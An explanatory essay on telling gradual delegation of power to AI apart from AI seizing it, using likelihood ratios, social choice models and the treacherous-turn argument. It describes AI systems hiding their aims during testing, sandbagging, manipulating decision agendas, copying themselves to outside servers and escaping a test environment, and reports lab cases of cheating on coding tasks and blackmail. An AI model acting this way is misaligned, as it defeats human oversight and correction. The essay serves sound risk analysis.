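# Warning signs that distinguish AI being given power from AI seizing it

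## The two pathways and what makes a sign distinguish them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by a large international group of experts, defines loss of control over artificial intelligence as a hypothesised outcome in which AI systems run outside anyone's control, and people cannot regain control or can do so only at extreme cost. The definition concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the agents that developers build on them. The experts disagree about how likely the outcome is. Some call it implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others take human extinction seriously as a possible result. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the same worry in the early decades of computing.

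AI systems could come to hold power in two ways. People might hand decisions to them a few at a time, for sensible reasons, until they could no longer take back control. Or an AI system might take power that nobody had granted it, after hiding its goals. These call for different precautions, because a cap on delegation does little against a system that steals its access, and catching a deceptive model doesn't help an institution whose staff no longer know how to run it. It therefore matters which of the two is under way, if either is, and what an outside observer would see in each case.

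### Power as the ability to settle outcomes

The philosopher Adam Bales separates two meanings of power in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise would not. Arguments that AI will seek power are mostly about power-to. Money, technology and computing capacity help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals has a reason to collect them. But an AI could gain a great deal of power-to without taking anything from anyone. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer and grows rich can do more than before, and so can her patients. Showing that a powerful AI would leave people powerless therefore takes a further argument.

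Bales describes three forms of human disempowerment. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life. Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and it could happen to people who remain comfortable. Bales imagines humans running the Earth undisturbed while AI systems decide what becomes of the rest of the galaxy. Disenfranchisement comes closest to losing the kind of power that matters for both pathways, which is the practical ability to determine what happens when people, or people and machines, want different things. This definition of power applies to a single ministry or company as well as to humanity.

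The word "practical" matters because people can keep formal authority after losing practical authority. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from open sources, points to documented cases of AI-assisted military targeting in which officers approved a system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, without examining how it had classified people. Those officers could refuse, but it is hard to argue that they decided much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards.

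People can also lose power without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence. The judges lose some control over events, but no AI system has started deciding cases, so this harm belongs to neither pathway.

### One company, three histories

Suppose a company that runs a region's electricity grid buys an AI system to forecast demand. The forecasts are good, so the system starts recommending which power stations should run, and later it schedules them while engineers hold a veto. The engineers use the veto less and less because their corrections usually cost money. A neighbouring company that still checks every schedule by hand charges more and loses customers. Nobody trains new engineers to balance a grid without the system, since everyone expects that job to disappear. In the tenth year, the regulator tells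 the company to put hospitals ahead of data centres during shortages. The board still has the legal right to switch the system off, but nobody at the company can make it follow the new rule, and nobody can run the grid without it.

This is the *delegation pathway*, in which people and institutions hand decisions to AI step by step until they can no longer direct or reverse the arrangement. The system in the story has no hidden aims. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes the mechanisms and argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any coordinated power-seeking by AI. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms that do not. People stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. Growth and apparent prosperity can hide the change while it happens. The paper's claim is about whole societies, though, and much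 of the argument depends on how changes in economies, states and cultures reinforce one another, which a story about one company cannot show.

Now suppose the company's first nine years look the same, but training has left the system with an aim that nobody intended. It has behaved well because revealing that aim early would invite correction. Meanwhile, it has collected passwords to neighbouring networks and put copies of itself on outside servers. One night it locks the engineers out of the control room. This is the *seizure pathway*, in which an AI system conceals aims its operators do not share and then takes power they did not grant. Researchers call it "scheming" when a system pursues such aims while appearing to comply.

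In a third history, the one most companies buying AI hope for, the system does just as much of the scheduling as before. But engineers run the grid without it one weekend every quarter, the company keeps a second supplier under contract, and when the regulator asks for hospitals to come first, the change takes a month. This is *safe adoption*, in which AI does much of the work while people keep the practical ability to direct, correct and replace it. People don't have to approve every action. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures can provide much of the oversight, so long as they preserve the ability to constrain the system when conditions change.

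Through year nine, someone reading the company's annual reports would have trouble telling these histories apart. In all of them the AI does most of the scheduling, the engineers rarely interfere and the electricity is cheap. Useful technology also produces many of the proposed signs of delegation, such as the share of decisions that AI makes or how seldom people overrule it. Showing that a sign fits the delegation pathway is therefore easy, but it proves little unless the sign also fits safe adoption badly.

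### Passive and active loss of control

The closest established terms are passive and active loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes them in a footnote. In passive scenarios, broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance, while the report's section on loss of control covers active scenarios. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes both in more detail. Passive loss occurs when people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Active loss occurs when AI systems behave in ways that undermine control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down.

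Delegation is mostly passive and seizure is active, but the two distinctions do not match exactly. The 2025 edition's active category includes systems that somebody has deliberately built or told to resist human control, and the edition notes that some AI researchers think humanity should cede control to superior machines. An operator who gave that instruction would share the system's aim and would have granted it the power, so the case falls outside the seizure pathway, even if everybody else experienced it as a seizure. Active loss of control also does not require concealment, so it would include a system that openly fought its own shutdown.

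*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) summarises passive loss as people ceasing to exercise meaningful oversight. This summary covers reversible cases, whereas the delegation pathway ends only when people can no longer take decisions back. A company that has stopped checking its AI but could start again fits the summary without having reached the end of the pathway.

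Speed doesn't reliably separate passive loss of control from active loss, because how fast control is lost is a separate question from who undermines it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which arrive in one overwhelming event, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up past a threshold. But active loss can be gradual too. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) worry about deception and self-preservation by AI systems, which are part of the active pathway, and still expect loss of control to emerge gradually. The two pathways can also combine. Bales defines takeover as AI actively seizing power, yet one of the premises he lists for its success is that humans will voluntarily hand a great deal of power to AI beforehand.

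Researchers have studied AI seizing power much more than AI being given it, but this reflects where they have looked and is little evidence of which pathway is likelier. For example, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and left passive and delegated routes out of scope. It graded the evidence for active loss of control "weakly plausible", which rates the quality and direction of the evidence and does not estimate probability.

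Uuk and colleagues and Kulveit and colleagues also seem to disagree about whether well-behaved AI would solve the problem. Uuk and colleagues hold that a system that robustly pursues its developers' intentions will remain controllable, and that good enough safeguards might keep a system with the wrong aims under control. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They can both be right, because Uuk and colleagues mean a developer's control over its own model and Kulveit and colleagues mean people's influence over the economy and the state. Evidence about a model's aims is therefore directly relevant to seizure but only loosely relevant to delegation.

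### From indicators to likelihood ratios

Governments have faced a similar problem with surprise attack. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook by a US intelligence analyst who specialised in strategic warning for three decades, traces warning intelligence to the early Cold War and the fear of another Pearl Harbor. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, apply warning intelligence to AI. They distinguish an *indicator*, which is something that would be worrying if observed, from an *indication*, which is documented evidence that it has happened. "An AI acquires resources without authorisation" is an indicator. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) records an indication of it, in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that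 hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in July 2026.

The think tank's list has seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of an objective nobody intended) and drift in a model's behaviour over time. All seven describe how AI systems behave. They don't measure how much control people have handed over or whether they could take it back, so the grid company in the first history could lose control completely without triggering any of them.

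An indication establishes that something happened. How far it should change anyone's mind depends on the *likelihood ratio*: the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The arithmetic is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a sign has probability 0.9 under delegation and 0.3 under seizure. The ratio is 3, so someone who began at 50:50 between the two should move to 3:1, or 75:25, in favour of delegation. If the sign has probability 0.9 under both, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 50:50, however alarming the sign is.

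Safe adoption complicates this. Suppose the sign is that AI makes a growing share of decisions, and an observer initially considers all three hypotheses equally likely. The probabilities here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Hypothesis | Belief before | Probability of the sign | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation | 33% | 0.9 | 43% |
| Safe adoption | 33% | 0.9 | 43% |
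| Seizure | 33% | 0.3 | 14% |

The sign doesn't help distinguish delegation from safe adoption, though it has made delegation look more likely and would seem useful to an observer who compared only delegation with seizure. A failed attempt to run the grid for a weekend without the AI would distinguish the two much better. If that failure has probability 0.9 under delegation and 0.1 under safe adoption, the likelihood ratio is 9, and an observer who thought the two equally likely would move to 90:10 in favor of delegation.

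The absence of a sign is also evidence. If a sign has probability 0.9 under delegation and 0.3 under seizure, its absence has probability 0.1 under delegation and 0.7 under seizure. An observer who starts at 50:50, looks properly and does not find the sign should lower the probability of delegation to about 12%. In this example, not finding the sign is stronger evidence than finding it would be. The foreword to Grabo's book makes a related point about military warning, where the first clue is sometimes "an absence of something".

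Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the signs are independent of each other under each hypothesis. If engineers veto less *because* the system now schedules more, counting both as evidence counts one fact twice. The probabilities are also judgements, since there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to estimate them. Estimating them is still useful because the analyst has to ask how probable the same observation would be if a rival account were true, a question they might otherwise skip.

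In their simplest forms, the two pathways would produce different patterns. Delegation would produce steady trends: each year AI makes more decisions, people intervene less, and they become less able to manage without it, with no particular day on which control changes hands. Seizure would produce few incidents, because a capable system with something to hide avoids them, and then a sudden break. Real cases could be messier. Bales notes that an AI facing possible retaliation might do better to gain power through trade than through force. Such a seizure could look like ordinary commerce for years. A harder problem is that a seizure would produce few incidents before the break, and so would safe adoption.

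## The view that AI will be given power, and the trends it predicts

Kulveit and colleagues think that what happened to the grid company in the first history could happen to a whole society. They base this on a claim about why institutions serve people.

### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence may matter more. Economies, governments and cultures have always needed human labour and thought to function, so they have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This need protects people even when nobody is campaigning.

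In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people, who can pay because they have jobs too. If AI does the work, that income stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what people want. People who own shares or receive a basic income might still live better than before, while AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. In a worse scenario, AI-run industries outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

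Earlier machines did not have this effect because they took over narrow tasks and people moved to other work. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both, and much of the argument depends on this. If people keep some large category of work, because AI does it badly or because customers insist on a human, employers and governments will still need them and part of the protection will survive.

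Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. Rentier states offer a partial test of whether this need gives citizens influence, because their governments live on oil revenue or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments can be less responsive to citizens, and they can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. This is some of the best evidence in the paper. But even an oil-funded dictatorship needs human police, who might refuse an order. A government with automated police would not need them, and no historical case shows how such a government would behave.

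The claim about culture has weaker support. Ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, which limited the harm they could do. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, an idea could spread even if its human followers didn't survive to pass it on. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar persona in other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the harm was small.

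### Why a society might fail to stop it

AI could be given power without anyone wanting that outcome. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas training a human specialist takes years, and it pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for the copies. A government that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning may fear falling behind one that does not. Companies and governments could both foresee the outcome and still decide that holding back would put them at too great a disadvantage.

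Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another moves the problem from one to the other. If AI takes most jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so they would protect their living standards by giving up some of their influence over the government. The government would be under pressure to automate too. Meanwhile, companies that profited from automation could spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and use the resulting laws to grow further.

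People with experience of government find at least the tax problem plausible. Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND, a US research organisation, ran 26 games on AI-driven economic crises with former officials, business leaders and others. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the players concluded that income tax revenue would shrink just as demand for public spending surged, and that they repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight. The games are weak evidence that any of this will happen, because the designers started the players in a crisis. But they suggest that someone can accept that job losses would weaken the tax base without accepting the rest of the theory.

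### What Kulveit and colleagues would measure

Most existing statistics were not designed to measure how much influence people have. GDP could grow quickly while people lose influence, and labour's share of GDP doesn't separate AI income from other capital income. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose new measures for each area.

| Area | Proposed measures |
| --- | --- |
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make; the scale of unsupervised AI spending; how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people |
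| Culture | How much widely consumed content people create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems become; changes in how ideas spread |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces; whether traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes |
| Links between areas | AI's part in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying and financial regulation |

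The list includes the complexity of legislation because citizens who cannot understand a law without an AI system's help cannot easily argue against it. This is an indirect measure, since laws can grow longer for many reasons unrelated to AI. Unsupervised spending is a more direct measure of AI's power because it covers money that AI systems spend without anyone's approval. But a company that lets an AI system buy office supplies freely may still be able to stop it at any time. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list how to distinguish helpful use of AI from the displacement of human influence as an open research question. Showing that these figures measure a loss of control would require separate evidence.

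### Counting who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, by RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026), models decision-making using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. The model uses *decisive coalitions*, sets of participants who settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

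In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members who agree can settle a vote. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. Suppose AI systems replace the human members one at a time.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
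| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AI holds two of the five seats, only one coalition can still decide without any AI, and it needs all three remaining humans to agree. A third AI member eliminates that coalition and creates the first one with no humans. Each AI member takes one seat, but the effects are uneven. The first removes six of the ten all-human coalitions while people still hold four seats, so reporting only the share of seats would understate the change.

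The coalitions in the table are also not equally likely. Two copies of the same model would probably vote alike most of the time. Suppose the two AI members always agree, while each of the three humans independently has an equal chance of voting yes or no. The humans are unanimous a quarter of the time. In the other three-quarters they split two to one and whichever side the AI pair joins wins, so the pair decides most votes even though humans hold most of the seats.

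Replacing a human with an AI system combines two of the mechanisms that Moon and Boudreaux describe. People lose a place in the decision, which they call human disenfranchisement, and AI gains one, which they call AI enfranchisement. Either can happen without the other. If two of the committee's five human members retire and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. Every coalition is still human, but a decision now needs the agreement of two people instead of three. If the committee instead keeps all five humans and adds two AI members, a majority is four of seven. The minimal coalitions are larger, but only five of the 35 are all human. An observer needs to track both the size of the coalitions and their membership to detect both changes.

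Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state, in which there is a single minimal coalition and it is decisive for every choice. Nobody outside it could then combine with anyone else to decide anything against it. They offer this as a reference point for judging how far a trend has gone, but a human dictator who decided everything alone would also fit the description. Five AI members voting by majority would have ten minimal coalitions, which is far from the end state by number, yet no human would have any say. Anyone using the number of coalitions as a warning sign would also have to check who was in them.

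### Choosing what people choose from

AI systems can also gain power without a formal decision-making role, by shaping which options reach the people who decide. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI agenda control.

Suppose the grid company's investment committee consists of five humans, and an AI system with no vote prepares the agenda. All ten minimal coalitions consist only of humans. The options are batteries, new power lines and a gas plant. Two members prefer batteries to lines and lines to gas. Another two prefer lines to gas and gas to batteries. The fifth prefers gas to batteries and batteries to lines. Batteries beat lines by three votes to two, lines beat gas by four to one, and gas beats batteries by three to two. Each option loses to one of the others, so the result depends on the order of the votes.

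| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines against gas | Lines | Lines against batteries | Batteries |
| Gas against batteries | Gas | Gas against lines | Lines |
| Batteries against lines | Batteries | Batteries against gas | Gas |

The AI system can obtain any of the three results by choosing which pair members vote on first. People cast every vote, and the minutes would record nothing unusual. Members who knew the order and one another's preferences could vote tactically in the first round, but that would only change which order leads to which result. The system could still obtain any of the three by choosing the order.

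Leaving options out takes even less ingenuity. If forty suppliers bid for a contract and an AI system shortlists three, the committee might choose unanimously from the three and never learn that it would have preferred one of the other thirty-seven. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people do not know about the options the AI has excluded.

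One could fix the coalition count by treating the system that writes the shortlist as a member of every decisive coalition. But an observer would first have to find out how much the shortlist affected the result by comparing it with the full set of bids. Human secretaries and consultants have some of this influence too, so a committee has not necessarily lost control just because an AI system prepares its options. It matters more whether the members can look at the discarded options and would notice if a good one were missing.

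### Slow trends that may speed up

On this view, an observer should see people steadily delegating more to AI systems, with few alarming events. Elections, board meetings and court hearings would continue as usual. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people overrule AI systems, how much time people have to decide, and how many kinds of task each system handles.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument also implies that the trends are connected. If people's loss of economic power leads to a loss of political power, industries that have replaced their workers should gain influence over the rules that govern them, and governments that depend less on income tax should become less responsive to the people who used to pay it. If AI use rose in many separate companies without such effects on politics or culture, that would fit the theory poorly.

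The change may not stay gradual. Moon and Boudreaux want their metrics to detect "nonlinear acceleration", and there are reasons to expect it. Someone who loses a role in a decision may also lose the practice, standing or income that would have helped them resist the next loss. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a related process in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular situation. AI that supplies good answers gives people less reason to learn for themselves, and the shared knowledge shrinks because it depends on their learning. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary, this can create a tipping point at a critical level of general knowledge. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off overall,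 but when agentic AI is very accurate, the harm outweighs the benefit. A company that measured only the quality of its AI's advice could therefore see steady improvement while the shared knowledge declined.

Wages could be similarly misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before it is complete. The model is an illustration, not a forecast, but if wages did follow this path, people would be earning more while they still had the most power to change course, so their higher pay would be weak evidence that they were keeping that power.

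Successful technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so a sudden acceleration in AI use would not show whether AI was being given power or seizing it. It would be more worrying if people's ability to manage without AI began to fall faster while AI's share of decisions kept rising at the same pace. Anyone who projected the early decline in that ability forward in a straight line would greatly overestimate how long people had before they lost it.

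The slow start also affects how to read expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise. The experts considered dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information the five most severe risks. Loss of human agency was not among them. They put the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% if companies and governments carried on as they were. Assuming pragmatic safeguards, they still gave five risks more than a 10% probability of catastrophe. Loss of human agency was not one of those either, though it stayed above 5%, as all 24 risks did.

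This ranking is some evidence that experts see more urgent problems elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, because the delegation pathway could be well under way in five years without yet having done catastrophic harm. The survey's definition of catastrophe includes a loss of more than $100 billion, more than a million deaths, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. A permanent loss of human control would be much worse than a $100 billion loss, so the 5% figure is not the experts' probability of permanent disempowerment. The experts rated power centralisation among the most severe risks. That risk overlaps with the argument, but it could also mean a few people using AI to rule everyone else.

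### What if people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, leave out feedback that would slow the danger down and include only feedback that makes it worse. They therefore show societies sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to organise against AI, others to organise against them, and countries to adopt it at different speeds. He also expects some people to grow attached to AI systems and others to resist because they feel their freedom is under threat. These reactions could redirect the trend or reverse it.

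Jedlička also points out that people respond to what they believe is coming. A financially sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a hypothesized threshold in the development of AI. Some planners already include such conflict in their scenarios. In seven games described in another report from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players had to respond to a Chinese influence campaign that exploited American anger about AI job losses and safety, and then to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The games' designers scripted the unrest, so the games are not evidence that it is likely, but they illustrate how different open conflict would look from a quiet decline.

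Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, so the charge that gradual scenarios ignore opposition is partly unfair to them. Their best reply is that people might resist and still lose. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. A government listens to protesters partly because it needs their taxes and cannot be sure that its soldiers will act against them. AI could remove each of these constraints, and could help the state predict unrest and shut it down early. Laws that limit AI might not hold either. The more profit a limit prevents, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that keep their limits may fall behind countries that don't.

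This reply works much better for late resistance than for early. While employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, people have the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. Much depends on whether people act before the loss affects them. If wages rise first, as in the simplified model, many might see no reason to act until it was too late. But they might act while they still had the means if Jedlička is right that expectations can move people as strongly as events. Kulveit and colleagues also believe that intervention is still possible. Jedlička's objection therefore casts more doubt on a smooth loss of power than on the claim that people could end up without it.

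Resistance would make the trends less steady. AI's share of decisions might fall after a strike or a new law and then recover, or fall in one country while it rose in another. A temporary drop would therefore not rule out the delegation pathway. A rise in overrides would not always mean better oversight, because staff who resented a system might reject its recommendations without examining them.

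Protest alone is also a poor guide, because people may protest whether or not they are losing control. The response to the protest is more informative. Suppose a law then requires an official to review every benefit refusal by an AI system. If the agency still has capable staff, they might overturn some refusals and have the system changed. If the agency can no longer process claims without the system, staff might approve its refusals in bulk, or the agency might obtain an exemption. To use invented figures, suppose the law has an 80% chance of leaving practice unchanged under delegation and a 20% chance under safe adoption. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so an observer who began at 50:50 would move to 80:20 in favour of delegation after seeing practice stay unchanged.

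A lack of protest is harder to interpret. People might be content, or they might have learned that protest achieves nothing. Looking at what earlier protests achieved would help show which is true.

The theory of gradual disempowerment predicts that places that restrict delegation to AI will lose business or influence to competitors that don't, and will then come under pressure to lift the restrictions. It would count against the theory if a country kept people in charge of its courts or welfare system for a decade, enforced the rule, and remained as prosperous and influential as its less restrictive rivals. The theory needs a prediction that could fail, because it would risk explaining every outcome if successful adoption, failed resistance and silence all counted as signs of disempowerment.

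## The view that AI will seize power without warning

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly outperform people at almost every intellectual task, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known argument about AI seizing power. His argument implies that an observer might follow every trend and still see nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, expect people to lose power through trends that an observer could follow for years.

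### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, describes a scenario that begins with years of safe progress. Driverless vehicles crash less as their software improves, and military robots that aim better kill fewer bystanders. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then build a more general system and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from affecting the outside world. It cooperates, and more convincingly as they make it smarter, so they let it out. The AI cooperates while it is weak, but once it is strong it strikes "without warning or provocation", which Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*.

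The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. A system has aims that its developers would try to change if they knew about them.
2. While the developers can still retrain it or switch it off, revealing those aims would probably stop it from achieving them.
3. Cooperating helps it, because developers give well-behaved systems more users, computing power and access.
4. Once nobody can stop it, it has no further reason to cooperate.

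Systems with harmless aims and systems with hostile ones would both cooperate, since either can do more if people trust it. If good behaviour during testing is about equally likely in both cases, observing it barely changes the odds that a system is safe.

The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* distinguishes two senses in which an AI might become impossible to stop. It might be able to take what it wants by force, or it might be able to resist shutdown and changes to its goals. The ability to resist could come first. For example, an AI might have copies on servers that its developers couldn't find while it still needed people to run the power stations. Discovery would then threaten it less, though it might keep cooperating because it still benefited from trade with people. If there were such an interval, it would be a good time to look for signs that the AI had become careless about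 being discovered.

Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might accept its own deletion if it expected the developers to build a successor with the same aims. It might fail in a way that taught the engineers a false lesson and made them trust the next system more. It might also fail the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), the blog of the legal scholar John Danaher, compares this to a skilled pool player who pretends to be bad at the game until the other player makes a big bet. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore reassuring only if the system was trying to do well.

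One version of this view doesn't require a long deception. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years the only way to do that is to give good answers and earn money, so it does. Then it becomes capable enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, there would have been no hidden plan for anyone to find. If the AI was still too weak to resist interference when it had the idea, it would start deceiving people only then.

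### Warnings from weaker systems

A *warning shot* is a visible but survivable failure that reveals a larger danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for halting frontier AI development in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online material, they say there may be some, but they don't expect one from a superintelligence, because a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that gave people time to shut it down. They think a survivable disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people could blame it on something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might respond that the danger lay in who was using AI, and ask to be left alone to build a better one for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies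 might say the remedy was a smarter model.

Yudkowsky and Soares think there have already been warnings, such as models that cheated on coding problems, pretended to have the values their developers wanted, and attempted blackmail in laboratory scenarios. In their view, the world has mostly ignored these warnings, partly because each behaviour was rare or appeared in a contrived test, and slightly worse behaviour will soon seem unremarkable too. They also doubt that harm will rise in proportion to ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

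They cite COVID-19 as a precedent for a wasted warning. Researchers still dispute whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic, but even the possibility did not lead governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. This is evidence that institutions may ignore warnings, not that there will be no warnings. Observers could still learn from the failures of weaker AI systems even if every government ignored them.

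Yudkowsky and Soares's point about repairs is more troubling for an observer. They say that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare and does not find out exactly what went wrong. By contrast, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to particular wiring near a leaking coolant line, and most of the later missions succeeded. If a model misbehaved because of a hidden aim, retraining might remove only the behaviour that would have revealed the aim, so incidents would become rarer while the danger stayed the same.

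### Why a careless system might not expose the others

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave a reason to doubt that a less careful system would act too soon and alert everybody while the most capable ones waited. He expected training an advanced model to cost far more than running it, so its owner would run many copies and most organisations would buy or rent one. Rivals that trained their own would imitate a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers would also build new models from old ones or with their help, which could pass on the same flaws. Most deployed systems might therefore be near copies with the same aims.

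If AI systems were near copies with the same hidden aims, they would have two fewer reasons to act early. A system with hidden aims might gamble on a poor chance of seizing power if it expected a rival with different aims to move first, or if its developer was about to replace it with a model that had different aims. Near copies would face neither threat from one another, because they would share the same aims. They could wait for the best moment and act together, and people would find it much harder to recover from that than from one system's attempt. The argument does not depend on a sudden jump in ability, since many companies could deploy such systems gradually.

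This holds only if "the same aims" means that one copy's success counts as success for the others. Two copies that each wanted control of the grid for itself would be rivals, however alike they were.

A secret is also harder to keep when many copies of an AI share it. If each of a million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving itself away on a given day, the chance that at least one would do so that day would be about 63%. Near copies would not slip independently, because an input that confused one would tend to confuse them all, so there might be long periods with no slips. But their similarity would also help investigators, who would have good reason to suspect the other copies if they found a hidden aim in one.

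### What has to be true

A treacherous turn of the strategic kind requires a system that meets four conditions at once. Each could turn out to be false.

| Condition | Why the view needs it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range aims | A system that cares only about its present task gains nothing by waiting | Models that have real chances to sacrifice a task for influence after it ends never take them |
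| Awareness of its situation | It has to know when people are testing it and whether an attempt would succeed | Models cannot tell tests from real use, or often attempt things that have no chance of working |
| Aims that survive retraining | Otherwise the system that finally has the power will want something else | Developers plant a known aim in a model, and ordinary retraining removes it even in situations that the retraining did not cover |
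| Ability to conceal | People could stop a system whose plans leaked | Inspectors keep finding planted aims as models become more capable |

Skill at long tasks is easy to mistake for the first condition. A system can plan a month's work without caring what happens afterward. Evidence that models complete longer projects each year shows that they could carry out a long plan, but not that they have one of their own.

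Ajeya Cotra's essay *Without specific countermeasures*, published on the blog Cold Takes, explains how training could reward deception. She imagines a model called Alex that understands how its developers train it and how they think. People make systematic errors when they judge its work, so Alex sometimes earns more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. While people are in control, its best policy is to look safe at all times. Awareness alone would not make Alex hostile, however. A model that knew it was being tested might behave well for the same reason that it behaved well everywhere else. Some current models can already recognise some tests, so there is little reassurance in the idea that a model won't know when it is being tested.

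The third condition is in tension with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that nobody can predict what aims training will produce. A system that waits for its successors to act needs them to share its aims, so training has to produce the same aims repeatedly. Both could be true if training produced consistent aims that nobody could predict in advance. Developers could then study the aims of one model to learn about the next, and a consistent process should be easier to correct than one that produced new aims each time. The tension is smaller for copies of a single model, which share their aims without further training.

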